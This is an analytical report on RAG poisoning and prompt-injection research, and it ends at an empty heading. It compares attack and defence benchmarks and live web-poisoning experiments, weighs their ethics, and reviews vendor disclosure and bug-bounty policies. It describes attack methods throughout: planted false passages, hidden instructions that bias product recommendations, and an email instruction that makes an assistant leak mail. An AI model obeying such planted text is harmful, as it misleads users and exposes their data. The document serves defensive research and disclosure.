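Zhang and colleagues tested 13 poisoning attacks and seven defences on five standard question sets and ten expanded variants. To make the variants, they had GPT-4o-mini write either five or 30 extra passages supporting the correct answer to each target question. They put the question at the start of each passage to make retrieval more likely. For Natural Questions, this added 500 or 3,000 passages to nearly 2.7 million, an increase of about 0.02% or 0.1%.

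The extra passages greatly reduced the success of the attacks:

| Attack on Natural Questions | Original store | Five correct passages added per question | 30 added per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, without access to the retriever | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Planted instruction to give the wrong answer, without access to the retriever | 94% | 16% | 8% |
| CorruptRAG-AK, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks* | 88% | 50% | 20% |

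For most questions, only one of the top five passages retrieved from the original store was correct, which left room for several planted ones. In the expanded stores, more of the top five were correct, which gave the model better evidence. The CorruptRAG-AK attack held up best, apparently because it makes each false text persuasive on its own. The benchmark and this attack share several authors, so an independent test would be useful.

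The expanded stores are unusually favourable to the defender. Few real documents begin with the exact question a user will ask, and few companies have 30 passages giving the same answer. A handbook that states the parental-leave rule once is closer to the original store. If the rule also appears in a list of common questions, a guide for new staff and a page for managers, the attacker's text competes with more correct passages, though probably fewer than in the benchmark's variants.

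A single technical setting can matter just as much. Phantom, another attack in the benchmark, makes a system refuse any question containing a chosen word. The attack never worked on Natural Questions when the retriever used cosine similarity, but it succeeded 97% of the time with the dot product, q·d, which omits the division by the vectors' lengths. A researcher who tested only one setting and assumed the other would give the same result would have been wrong.

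Results for defences also depend on the collection. A filter for unnatural-looking text reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate only from 62% to 60%. TrustRAG, which discards suspicious passages and lets the model use its own knowledge, cut it to 5%, but the system then answered 68% of the questions correctly, compared with 82% for an undefended system that was not under attack. TrustRAG often discarded every retrieved passage, including harmless ones. The model could still answer Wikipedia questions using what it had learned in training. It would not have learned the contents of an unpublished company handbook, so the defence might leave the assistant unable to answer questions about it.

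### The same attack on different collections

Thornton compared collections directly, using an attack that planted documents in pairs. The attack counted as an overall success if both documents appeared among the retrieved passages and the pair stayed hidden during ordinary use, meaning it appeared for fewer than 30% of harmless questions.

Thornton tested 50 attacks on 67,941 documents from a question-and-answer site about computer security. Vector search retrieved both planted documents in 19 attacks (38%), but combining it with keyword search reduced that to zero. The attacker had designed the documents to match the question's meaning, and they shared too few of its exact words. Keyword search did worse in tests by Pereira and colleagues, whose planted passages shared the questions' wording, so it seems to help only against attackers who haven't prepared for it.

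Thornton then tested attackers who had prepared for the combined search. They got both documents retrieved in every trial, and 20% to 44% of the attacks also met the condition on harmless questions. Thornton compares these figures with the earlier 38% and concludes that combined search makes attacks significantly harder, but the 38% counts retrieval alone. By the stricter measure, the original attack on vector search succeeded only 6% of the time, so prepared attackers did better against combined search than unprepared ones did against vector search. This comparison is also imperfect, because the later trials used a sample of 2,000 documents instead of the full collection.

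Thornton reports a 0% success rate for 25 attacks on a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, even though the system retrieved the planted documents every time. The attacks counted as failures because the documents also appeared for at least 92% of harmless questions, so none of the attacks stayed hidden. That matters to an attacker who wants to avoid notice, but one who wants to mislead as many employees as possible might want a false page to appear in answers about leave, pay and pensions. *PoisonedRAG*'s success rate doesn't require attacks to stay hidden, so its 97% and Thornton's 0% measure different things.

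The choice of language model can change the result even when the documents stay the same. In *LeakDojo*, one extraction attack on the Enron emails obtained 88.3% of the maximum possible with 200 queries when the system used Gemini 3 Flash, and 6.8% when it used DeepSeek-V3. The retriever found similar amounts of text in both cases, but the models differed in how much of it they repeated. A different attack obtained 64.4% from DeepSeek-V3, so the low figure didn't mean the model was safe.

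The effect of a safety filter also depends on the knowledge base. Coşğun and colleagues added the same filter to all five of their systems. It blocked 1.2% of attack queries on a store of scientific papers and 40.8% on a store of Wikipedia passages. The team suggests that Wikipedia passages on historical conflicts and protected groups set off the filter, which labelled about half of the blocked material as hateful. If so, the filter was reacting to the subject matter as well as to the attack.

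### Can a vendor dismiss a laboratory result?

A vendor that receives a report based on an isolated test may reply that the researcher attacked her own system and that the real product works differently. This objection is sometimes fair. Commercial systems usually split documents into chunks and often use a reranker, a second model that reorders the retrieved passages before the first model sees them. *Confundo* (2026) reports that many attack studies use documents too short to be split. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) showed that existing attacks became much less effective once the system split and reranked documents.

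But both teams then built attacks that worked better under these conditions, so a vendor can't assume that extra processing will protect its product. The objection is also weak if the vendor distributes its software openly. A researcher who runs the published version with default settings has tested the product itself, although a deployer may have changed those settings.

For a closed product, the researcher can approximate the pipeline by copying the documented chunk size, search method and model, and trying several values for each setting the vendor doesn't disclose. If the attack works across all of them, the vendor has less reason to think its own settings are an exception. She can also send the invented documents and the test script with her report so the vendor's engineers can run the test on the real pipeline.

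Thornton copied 156,777 public technical documents from a major network security company and searched them with a freely available embedding model. Three attacks designed for other collections failed, while three designed for this collection and its embedding model all reached first or second place in the results. This supports the view that attackers must adapt to their target, but three trials are very few. An attack that works half the time would succeed in all three trials one time in eight. Thornton also changed both the documents and the embedding model, so the test can't show which change made the first three attacks fail. The documents were real, but the company's own assistant may search them differently.

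A rebuilt system can also give a useful estimate of what an attack would cost. Coşğun and colleagues recorded how much text their attack sent and received, and estimated that recovering half of their store of scientific papers would cost about $6.69 at commercial rates for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. They did not run the attack on that model, and they note that the estimate doesn't show whether the model would reveal the passages.

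If the vendor still doubts the result, the researcher can confirm it once in an account she owns, using invented documents and a canary. This is a live test, so she needs the permissions that apply to the vendor's service. One success shows that the real product has the weakness, and she can run the repeated trials on her own system.

One failed attempt proves much less. An attack that works 20% of the time has an 80% chance of failing on a single attempt and about an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row. The product may also need time to index the planted document, as Copilot did in the ConfusedPilot experiments. A researcher who asked her question before indexing finished would see the correct answer and might conclude that the product was safe.

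## When is it acceptable to test on a live service or the open web?

A live test is easiest to justify when testing a copy of the system wouldn't answer the research question, few outsiders are likely to see the planted text, and believing it would do them little harm. A researcher can usually meet these conditions by working in her own account, with the vendor's permission, and planting a made-up handbook. On the open web, she can't ask permission from everyone who might read her page, and she can't be sure that deleting it removes every copy. Several teams have planted made-up pages there with little apparent risk, but most of their precautions also made the tests less like real attacks.

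### What a copy leaves out

Companies that run AI search services don't reveal exactly how they find and rank pages. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT's web search in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* and couldn't tell whether it used OpenAI's own search engine, another company's, or both. Although a researcher can try every plausible chunk size on a home-built copy, she can't use it to reproduce an unknown ranking of the whole web.

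The team planted false pages on topics with little or no other information on the web, known as data voids. Some pages were on a website more than six years old, and others were on new sites that the team had submitted to Google. Gemini used or linked to the planted page in 78% of its answers when the page was on the older site and 14% when it was on a new one. For ChatGPT, tested on the same pages, the figures were 38% and 43%. The team could not have predicted this difference between the two services from a laboratory copy.

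Live tests can also correct predictions. Before planting anything, Guerra and colleagues analysed which features of ordinary web pages were associated with retrieval by ChatGPT. Pages with statistics had about twice the odds of being retrieved, and the association was similar for precise technical terms. In the live experiment, pages with these and three other favourable features did no better than pages without them. Only ten of the 56 pages lacked the features, so the test could have missed a small effect.

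Caching is another hidden part of these products. In *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked several services to open web addresses the services had supplied earlier. Some replied that they couldn't reach the sites. The team suspects that those services answer some questions from stored snapshots and open pages by a separate route.

### How a planted page can reach bystanders

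Stored snapshots are also a reason for caution, because a service may keep using a false page after the researcher deletes it. In the data-void study, AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages) had found the pages on the old website within ten days of launch. The companies may have kept the text for search or for training future models, but the researchers could not check whether they had.

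While the page is online, anyone who asks about its subject may receive the false claim, often with no hint that it rests on a single obscure page. Guerra and colleagues examined 149 answers that used or cited their planted content, and only 40 expressed any doubt about it. A warning appeared in 41% of these answers when the question sounded sceptical but in 16% when it was neutral, so people with no reason for suspicion were less likely to be warned.

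### Fifty fictional products on one domain

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested whether a seller could make AI search services favour its products. They put 50 dummy pages advertising fictional cameras, books and news sources on their own domain, spylab.ai. Some pages contained hidden instructions to the model. They then asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity for recommendations and told them to look on that domain.

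Without an attack, Bing always recommended both of two comparable fictional cameras. When one camera's page carried a hidden instruction, Bing recommended that camera about 2.5 times as often as the other. In a comparison with real cameras from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, the attack raised the recommendation rate for the fictional cameras from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real ones. When several sellers attacked at once, all of them received fewer recommendations than if none had.

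The pages ranked too low to appear in ordinary searches for cameras, so shoppers were unlikely to see them. The team also made sure that no page described a real product or company as dangerous. But the researchers asked specifically for cameras from spylab.ai, which real shoppers don't do, so they skipped the stage at which an attacker's page competes for a place in the search results. Their figures measure only what happens after a service retrieves the page, not how often it would retrieve it.

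Nestaas and colleagues acknowledged this bias and ran a smaller test with an ordinary question. They added a footnote to their laboratory's GitHub page claiming that GitHub was the only reliable source about the laboratory's work. When they asked about the laboratory without naming a domain, Perplexity repeated the claim, and both services often failed to cite the laboratory's main website, although it was the top search result. Other users could have received the same answer, but the false claim concerned only the researchers' own laboratory. Making false claims only about oneself is a good way to keep a live test realistic without involving anyone else's reputation.

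### Invented names and a warning in a picture

Luo and colleagues built two deceptions around invented names. The first was V50TAIS, a supposed cryptocurrency platform whose documentation contained sample code. Anyone who ran the code would have sent a private access key to the platform's server. The second was a pair of websites about a fictional subject, one serving as the official site and the other as a phishing copy that went online about three weeks later.

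The researchers wrote on the copy that it was the only reliable source and warned readers against the original. They also changed some facts so that they could tell which site an answer came from. For example, the copy listed a fictional species as critically endangered, while the official site listed it as of least concern.

The team queried eight language models through Perplexity. All eight reproduced the harmful code without a warning and treated the phishing site as the genuine one. Only two drew on both sites. This is weaker evidence than eight independent successes, because the models all relied on Perplexity to find the pages. Another search service might not have retrieved them.

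Before building the sites, the researchers checked the main search engines to make sure no person or organisation used the names. They put a prominent picture on the pages with a warning that the site was for testing. The server named in the sample code didn't exist, so no one would have received a key sent there. That protection lasts only while the researchers keep the domain, since a later owner could set up a working server at the same address.

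Putting the warning in a picture protects visitors without necessarily spoiling the experiment, because a person sees it while a service that reads only the page's text may miss it. If the service misses the warning, so will anyone who reads the chatbot's answer without opening the page. These readers were protected mainly because nobody outside the study had a reason to ask about V50TAIS.

### Fifty-six false claims in data voids

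Guerra and colleagues avoided naming a domain in their questions. Two team members drafted 90 false claims, and the others rejected any that seemed harmful or that the web already covered, leaving 56. One was that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. ChatGPT then wrote one professional-looking article of 700 to 1,000 words for each remaining claim.

The team put 20 articles on the old website, 21 on new sites submitted to Google, and the other 15 on new sites left for search engines to find on their own. After 25 days, the team asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. Planted content, or a link to it, appeared in 156 of the 504 answers (31%).

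The rate was 56% for articles on the old website, 29% for those on submitted new sites and zero for the rest. The overall rate of 31% therefore depends on how many articles the team placed in each group. That rate also applies only to people who ask about a claim after hearing it elsewhere, because the questions contained the attacker's terms or premise.

The team didn't promote the articles and took them all offline when the experiment ended. It turned off the setting that would have let OpenAI train on the team's conversations, and slowed down when ChatGPT limited its accounts. It dropped an invented medical regimen because the regimen might harm outsiders who came across it, and rejected conspiracy claims, such as hidden vaccine side effects, to avoid amplifying existing debates.

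Some of the other claims were more potentially harmful than the one about the red aircraft. The ethics statement describes the news events used in the study as benign, but the paper acknowledges an exception in a footnote: one article linked the Epstein case to a fictional acrylic-nail business. Another article alleged that audits of election technology enable hidden vote manipulation, which resembles real conspiracy theories. That article was in the group that never appeared in an answer, but an article about a hair tool that supposedly cures headaches appeared in eight of nine answers.

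The articles also did not say they were fictional, because the instructions to ChatGPT ruled out disclaimers. A disclaimer in the text might have led the services to discount the articles, but the researchers could have put one in an image, as Luo and colleagues did. Anyone who followed a chatbot's citation to an article would then have learned that the claim was invented.

### What each safeguard costs

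| Safeguard | Protection for outsiders | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the researchers' domain in the question | The page can rank too low for ordinary searches | The test skips the competition for a place in the results |
| Using a name that nobody else uses | Outsiders have no reason to search for it | No genuine source competes with the false one |
| Putting a warning in a picture | Visitors to the page learn that it is a test | Little, unless the service also reads pictures |
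| Leaving the page for search engines to find | Fewer people and crawlers reach it | The service may never retrieve it |
| Choosing a harmless claim | Someone who believes it loses little | Services may treat dangerous claims more cautiously |
| Removing the page soon after launch | Fewer people can see it | The service may not have indexed it yet |

Tests on invented web pages can fail for reasons unrelated to the attack or defence being studied. In *Web Intellectual Property at Risk*, Zhong, Kafai and colleagues (2025) tested notices in web pages that asked AI services not to reproduce the contents. They built ten fictional sites and also used two real people's homepages, with the owners' consent. Gemini couldn't retrieve the fictional sites even when given their exact addresses, and a less careful team might have mistaken this for compliance with the notices. Only the real homepages allowed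 the researchers to learn how Gemini responded to the notices.

Testing on real pages with their owners' consent makes a study somewhat more realistic, but few owners are likely to agree. Zhong and colleagues' Gemini results come from two homepages, too few to show much about the web in general.

Researchers can also measure some risks without adding false content to the web. In another part of their study, Luo and colleagues chose 100 existing malicious websites and searched for related keywords on seven AI services. About 34% of the responses cited a malicious site. The team told the services what it had found and didn't publish the harmful addresses. Because they used existing sites, the researchers couldn't compare the same page with and without an attack.

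### A team that decided not to test

Rossi, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, sorted known attacks into ten classes. They tried some direct injections, in which the user types the hostile text, but chose not to test indirect ones, because hiding an instruction in a web page would have meant leaving harmful or false text online for a long time. In another class, the attacker persuades people to paste a hostile prompt into a chatbot. A realistic test of this would have needed participants who didn't know the prompt was hostile.

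This was a sensible choice for a catalogue of attacks that others had already demonstrated, but it would not have worked for a study of how often such attacks succeed. A team running that kind of study could still do part of the work with a mock search interface.

### Cases where false content reached the public

In 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a skin condition called "bixonimania". According to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, the supposed causes were too much screen time and eye-rubbing. The team uploaded two fake studies to a preprint server, a site where scientists post papers before peer review, to see whether language models would treat them as genuine.

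Chatbots later presented the disease as real, as Smithsonian magazine reported in *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* explained that several popular chatbots might have suggested it to someone with sore, itchy eyes. Feedbagel's summary of the coverage, *Researchers Create Fake Disease to Test AI Detection*, adds that some researchers also missed the deception, despite obvious clues. Both fake studies have since been taken down.

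The BBC reporter Thomas Germain tried something similar in February 2026, as he described in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*. He published a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, and put himself first, citing a championship that didn't exist. A passage of the article reposted by Giacomo (2026), in a mailing-list message of the same title, adds that the other journalists on the list were either fictional or had given permission. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries in Google Search were repeating his claim to first place.

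Few people were probably misled. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* noted that Google's data showed essentially no search interest in the topic. The publicity may also have led to corrected answers. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) quoted a later answer in which the chatbot Grok described Germain's page as deliberately fake, though one answer doesn't show that every service had corrected itself.

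The "hypocrite commits" study, which caused a public dispute in 2021, raised the same problem of experimenting on people without their knowledge in non-AI research. Researchers submitted deliberately flawed code changes, known as commits, to open-source projects, including Linux, to see whether the maintainers would catch them. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) reports that both open-source developers and security researchers judged the study unethical, and that its authors withdrew their paper. They and their university's ethics board had failed to recognise it as research on human subjects, even though the review process it attacked consisted of maintainers reading the code.

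It could be a mistake for researchers to plant text in a shared wiki or a public encyclopedia, because the editors who remove it and the readers who see it before then become part of the experiment.

### Judging bixonimania by consequences and by consent

The usual ethical guide for such work is the Menlo Report of 2012, which applies older principles for research on human subjects to computer security. Kohno and colleagues describe it as drawing on beneficence, justice and respect for persons. It extends these principles beyond a study's participants, because research on live systems can affect people who never agreed to take part.

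Kohno and colleagues use invented dilemmas to show how these principles can conflict. In one, researchers find a flaw in a medical implant whose maker has gone out of business. Nobody can repair the flaw, and in the scenario nobody will ever exploit it. Telling patients would respect their right to know, but could frighten some into giving up a device that prolongs their lives. Someone who judges by consequences would keep quiet, while someone who judges by rights would tell them. Kohno and colleagues don't choose between these approaches, and they warn researchers against picking whichever one supports a decision they have already made.

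There is a fairly strong case that the benefits of the bixonimania experiment outweighed its harms. It showed that a couple of fake papers could put an invented disease into chatbots' medical advice, and a dishonest seller of eye drops could do the same. Most people who believed they had the condition would probably have rested their eyes and come to no harm. The serious risk was that someone with a real eye disease would accept the false explanation and put off seeing a doctor. That would probably be rare, but the team could not count the people who received the advice or find them afterwards.

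The case is much weaker on consent. People who asked chatbots about sore eyes wanted medical help and hadn't agreed to take part in a test. Ethics boards sometimes allow researchers to deceive participants if the risk is small and the researchers explain the deception afterwards, but here no one could explain it directly to the people affected. Scientists who used the preprint server were also entitled to expect that its papers described real research.

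Researchers could learn much of the same lesson without these problems, as Germain did with his hot-dog page. He put a harmless claim on his own website, and the real people he named had agreed. His page couldn't show whether chatbots take more care with medical claims, so there was good reason to test a medical claim too. But a researcher could do that with an invented condition whose name appears nowhere else and whose symptoms don't match any real complaint. She could describe it on an unpromoted page, with a warning in a picture, and ask the chatbots about it by name. Chatbots would then be very unlikely to give it as a diagnosis to patients describing sore eyes. Since that safer design was available, the benefits of the bixonimania experiment don't justify its use of people seeking medical advice.

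### When an isolated test reaches real systems

A researcher can also run a live test by accident if a system she believes is isolated can still reach a real one. Suppose she automates her test of the handbook assistant. She copies the company wiki and has an AI agent plant false leave rules in the copy, ask the assistant questions and rewrite the rules that fail. If the copied software still contains the password for the real wiki, the agent may edit the page that employees use. Telling the agent that everything is a simulation could make this more likely, because it would have less reason to stop when something looked real.

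The researcher therefore has to enforce the isolation outside the model. She should replace every real password with one that works only on the copy, and block outgoing connections from the test machine. If the test needs a hosted model, she can allow a connection to that service alone. Before she starts the agent, she can run a script that tries to reach the real wiki and an outside website. If either attempt succeeds, the agent isn't isolated and she shouldn't start it.

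## Is a weakness in retrieval a vulnerability that a vendor will accept?

A vendor will probably accept a report that outsiders can use its assistant to steal an employee's email, but reject one that the assistant repeated a false sentence from a wiki. If the assistant reveals a deployer's files, the decision will likely depend on who was allowed to read them. The largest vendors' published rules broadly fit this pattern, although most AI vendors have no rules specific to AI. Disagreements over whether to accept a report are, at root, about what counts as a vulnerability.

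### Two definitions of a vulnerability

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes two positions. On the outcome view, a vulnerability is anything that lets someone break a system's rules, written or implied, about who may read or change its data, however the attack works. If a typed command that makes a database leak customer records is a vulnerability, so is a sentence in an email that makes a language model leak the same records. The definition in ISO/IEC 29147 fits this view because it covers any behaviour that violates a security policy.

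On the expected-behaviour view, a RAG system is meant to answer from the text it retrieves, so it is working as designed even when it repeats a false statement from that text. A vulnerability is a departure from the design, which means the false answer doesn't count as one. Some vendors add that bug bounties pay for separate faults that an engineer can correct, and that nobody can stop a model from treating retrieved text as true by changing a few lines of code. They conclude that reports about this tendency should go to the people who train the model.

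Difficulty of repair is a reason to handle reports of a retrieval weakness differently, but the weakness can still be a vulnerability. A flaw in a medical implant is still a flaw after the maker has gone out of business. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that weaknesses in machine learning are often fundamentally different from those in ordinary software, because a model is shaped by data rather than by a programmer's logic, and concludes that disclosure practices must adapt.

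The argument about design is harder to answer because it depends on how one describes the design. An assistant that gives parental leave as four weeks has done its job if that job was to answer from the retrieved text, but not if it was to tell employees the company's real rule.

The outcome view has a similar difficulty with the word "integrity". In computer security, integrity usually means that only authorised people can change the data. An employee who writes a false figure on a wiki that all staff may edit hasn't broken that rule, even if the assistant then repeats the figure. Whether the false answer counts as a vulnerability depends on whether integrity also covers the truth of what the assistant tells people, and neither definition settles that.

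### A leaked mailbox, a false wiki page and a pay annex

Suppose a stranger emails an employee, and her AI assistant retrieves the message when she asks for a summary of the week. The assistant follows an instruction hidden in the message and sends the stranger the contents of another email. On the outcome view, this is clearly a vulnerability, because a stranger has read private mail.

A vendor that considers the behaviour expected can accept the report too. It may be unable to stop the model from following instructions in retrieved text, but it can often close the route by which the data left. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes a leak that the blog's author reported to both OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. That May, Microsoft generally stopped Bing Chat from loading images, which closed the route but did not make the model less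 likely to follow such instructions. OpenAI, which had no bug bounty when the report arrived, showed little interest in fixing the leak at the time. It has since published a paper on its protections against such leaks.

The false wiki page is a much weaker case. If any employee may edit the wiki, the attacker has broken no access rule. If she used a stolen password, the weakness is in the wiki's login and has little to do with retrieval. A researcher has a better case if she can show that the software failed to enforce an existing rule, because the vendor can fix that. For example, the assistant might have answered from an unapproved draft even though the deployer had restricted it to pages approved by the personnel department.

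Whether the pay annex leak is a vulnerability depends on who had permission to open the annex. If the document store lets only managers open it, and the assistant quotes it to a temporary worker, the software has failed to check permissions, which is a vulnerability on both views. If the personnel department put the annex in a folder open to all staff, the software followed its settings, and the vendor can fairly reply that the deployer made the mistake. In that case, the researcher should tell the deployer.

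The hardest case is a custom GPT whose builder has told the model to keep a file secret. Judged by outcome, a leak violates the builder's stated policy, but a vendor can answer that an instruction to a model is not an access control.

### OpenAI's reply to the CtrlRAG team

Many RAG systems show users the passages behind an answer, which is supposed to make the systems more trustworthy. In *CtrlRAG*, Sui, Yuan and colleagues (2026) exploited this feature. An attacker who can see the list of passages and edit a document in the store can reword the document until it ranks higher. The team planted five documents per question in a collection of 8.8 million, and a system using GPT-4o gave the wrong answer they wanted for 90% of 50 questions.

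The team worked on its own machines with public datasets and reached the commercial models through their normal interfaces. It also attacked ChatRTX, an NVIDIA product that runs on the user's own computer, after loading it with web pages the team had collected.

Sui and colleagues then reported their findings to vendors including OpenAI and DeepSeek. The team handling OpenAI's bug bounty replied that model safety issues didn't fit the programme well, because they often need substantial research and aren't individual bugs that someone can fix directly. It sent the researchers to a feedback form for model behaviour, which they filled in. In their ethics statement, the researchers mention no reply from DeepSeek and no result from the form, but they promise updates on the project's website.

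The reply is weak evidence of what OpenAI thought of this attack. TechTarget quoted nearly the same words from the bounty's public page when the programme opened in 2023, so the researchers seem to have received the standard answer.

OpenAI also had a reasonable case for declining. The researchers had supplied the retriever and the documents, and GPT-4o received only the passages they sent it. Whoever builds a RAG system decides whether to show the ranking to people who can also edit the documents, and OpenAI couldn't change that decision for other companies. ChatRTX was a complete RAG product, so NVIDIA was at least as suitable a company to notify. The ethics statement names OpenAI and DeepSeek only as examples and doesn't mention whether the team told NVIDIA.

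A researcher whose report falls outside the bounty still keeps some of the programme's benefits. Under an older version of its rules, when the top reward was $20,000, OpenAI extended safe harbour to research on model issues if the researcher followed the policy. It didn't pay for reports sent through the form, but said it might reward academic work on model safety in very limited cases. The content of a model's answers was out of scope unless it had an additional, directly verifiable security impact on a service the bounty covered. A mailbox leak in ChatGPT could therefore qualify, but not a persuasive false document in a home-built store.

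### Disclosure policies at 264 vendors

Piao and colleagues examined how common such rules are. They took nine lists of AI products from Gartner, a market research company, and removed duplicates to get 264 vendors. They looked for each vendor's disclosure policy on bug-bounty platforms, in the standard file where websites list security contacts, and through web searches, and found 168 documents. Two researchers independently coded a sample of the passages on AI and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). The team also used archived pages to trace changes to the policies up to August 2025.

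Ninety-six vendors (36%) had no discoverable disclosure channel, not even an email address for security reports. Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks. About half of the companies that train models mentioned AI, and 8% lacked a channel, compared with 68% of vendors of data science and machine-learning platforms. The sample excludes companies that only put a chatbot on their website, so it provides little evidence about deployers such as the company with the handbook.

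The team then counted how often the policies placed each kind of AI weakness in or out of scope:

| Weakness named in the policy | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Data leakage from the model | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safety rules) | 3 | 8 | 27% |
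| Hallucination (plausible invention) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucination, but its counts work out to 14%. The difference hardly matters with so few policies. If one more vendor had excluded data poisoning, the share accepting it would have fallen from 86% to 75%. The percentages also leave out vendors that didn't mention the weakness. Ten policies accept prompt injection, which is 71% of those that mention it but only about 4% of the 264 vendors.

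The figure of six vendors for data poisoning doesn't show that those vendors would accept reports about false wiki pages. The study lists poisoning among weaknesses of the model itself, and in a vendor's policy the term may refer to corrupted training data. Hallucination doesn't fit the wiki case either, because the assistant is accurately repeating its source. A vendor's list may therefore have no item that describes a poisoned knowledge base.

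Her choice of words could therefore affect the outcome. When policies described a weakness by the security goal it broke, such as access to another customer's data, they placed it in scope 29 times out of 32. This doesn't prove that rewording a report gets it accepted, since those weaknesses may be more serious. Still, a vendor can tell which rule has failed from the heading "a temporary worker can read the managers' pay annex", but not from "RAG extraction attack".

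Vendors gave several reasons for excluding AI weaknesses. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five objected that the results weren't reproducible, and four considered the risk low. Only two, one of them OpenAI, argued that they couldn't patch the weakness, although that argument was prominent in the CtrlRAG case. A researcher can address the more common objections by repeating her test and showing who would suffer harm.

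Safe-harbour terms appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, about 32 of 48, compared with 18% of those that didn't. Vendors that mentioned AI had fuller policies in general, and were also more likely to state a response time and define what researchers could test, so mentioning AI probably doesn't itself cause a vendor to protect researchers.

A vendor may accept a report of an AI flaw even if its policy doesn't mention AI. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, had no AI terms in its policy but had patched a flaw that let an injected prompt run code on a user's machine. The study examined only what vendors had written down, so it couldn't measure how their staff decided individual cases.

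### What the large vendors accept now

OpenAI has widened its rules since it rejected the CtrlRAG report. In March 2026, it opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty for risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The programme covers third-party text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or take a harmful action. DIGIT reported that the programme extends to the connectors that link agents to email, databases and file storage, so researchers now have an obvious place to report the mailbox leak. Ordinary jailbreaks remain out of scope.

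The attack must work at least half the time. This requirement addresses the complaint about reproducibility and keeps staff from investigating flukes, but it's a poor measure of danger. A malicious email that succeeds on one attempt in five is well below the threshold, yet an attacker who sends ten will probably succeed at least once.

A report about a false wiki page would have to go through the programme's case-by-case route, where OpenAI may reward other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The older bounty also required a discrete fix, and since the requirement remains, a researcher should propose one, such as a setting that ranks approved pages above pages anyone can edit.

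Google distinguishes attacks by whom they affect. In its first criteria for AI reports, Google (2023) accepted prompt injections into tools whose output is used to make decisions that directly affect victims, but excluded misleading or factually incorrect content that a user produces in her own session. Google's later *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* kept both provisions. If personnel software automatically refused leave because of an instruction planted in a wiki page, a report would have a good chance of acceptance under the first provision. If a researcher poisoned her own document store and received a wrong answer, her report would probably be excluded under the second. The rules didn't clearly settle the case in between, where a colleague reads the false answer and acts on it herself.

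In October 2025 Google launched a separate reward programme for AI. SecurityWeek reported rewards of up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 for leaks of sensitive data. Both categories are defined by what an attack does and don't specify how it must work.

Piao and colleagues' study of 264 vendors lists Microsoft, Anthropic and Google among nine vendors that actively supported AI reports as of August 2025. Microsoft had changed its AI rules more often than any other vendor and published a separate severity table for AI flaws. Anthropic invited reports on any model safety concern in Claude. That could include a persuasive false document, but inviting a report doesn't commit the company to treating it as a vulnerability or paying for it.

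Anthropic and OpenAI also run bounties for jailbreaks that draw out information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers must be accepted into these programmes and sign a confidentiality agreement, and that the companies grade submissions against criteria the researchers can't see. These programmes don't cover a leaked pay annex, so a researcher should check that a bounty covers her finding before agreeing to its secrecy terms.

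OpenAI uses both definitions in its policy on CVE identifiers (OpenAI, 2025). The policy covers weaknesses that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems and data, which is the outcome view. But it excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and similar model behaviour, and directs those reports to other channels.

### The UK's advice on safeguard bypasses

In September 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute proposed borrowing from software disclosure without first settling the argument over definitions. Their joint post, *From bugs to bypasses* (AI Security Institute), concerns safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from doing something harmful, such as training it to refuse or adding a separate program to check its output. *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) quotes a passage that lists indirect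 prompt injection among the ways to bypass safeguards.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the agencies advise developers to define the programme's scope clearly, deal with the weaknesses they already know about before launch, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also warn that sorting the reports could take a lot of work, and that having a programme doesn't in itself make a model safer. Rowe reports in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the agencies want developers to have mature security management first, because those without it may mishandle the reports they receive.

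The vendor of the handbook software could apply this advice by accepting reports of any document that makes the assistant send data outside the company, and of any answer drawn from a file the user isn't allowed to open. It could exclude reports of false statements written by people who are allowed to edit the page. A researcher might dislike the exclusion, but she would know about it before spending a month on the work.

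The advice suits the mailbox leak better than the false page. Hidden instructions may have to get past a safeguard, but the assistant may have no safeguard against a plausible mistake, such as an ordinary sentence giving the wrong number of weeks. The agencies also left open how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where the model will be used, and how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models.

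### Three ratings for SearchLeak

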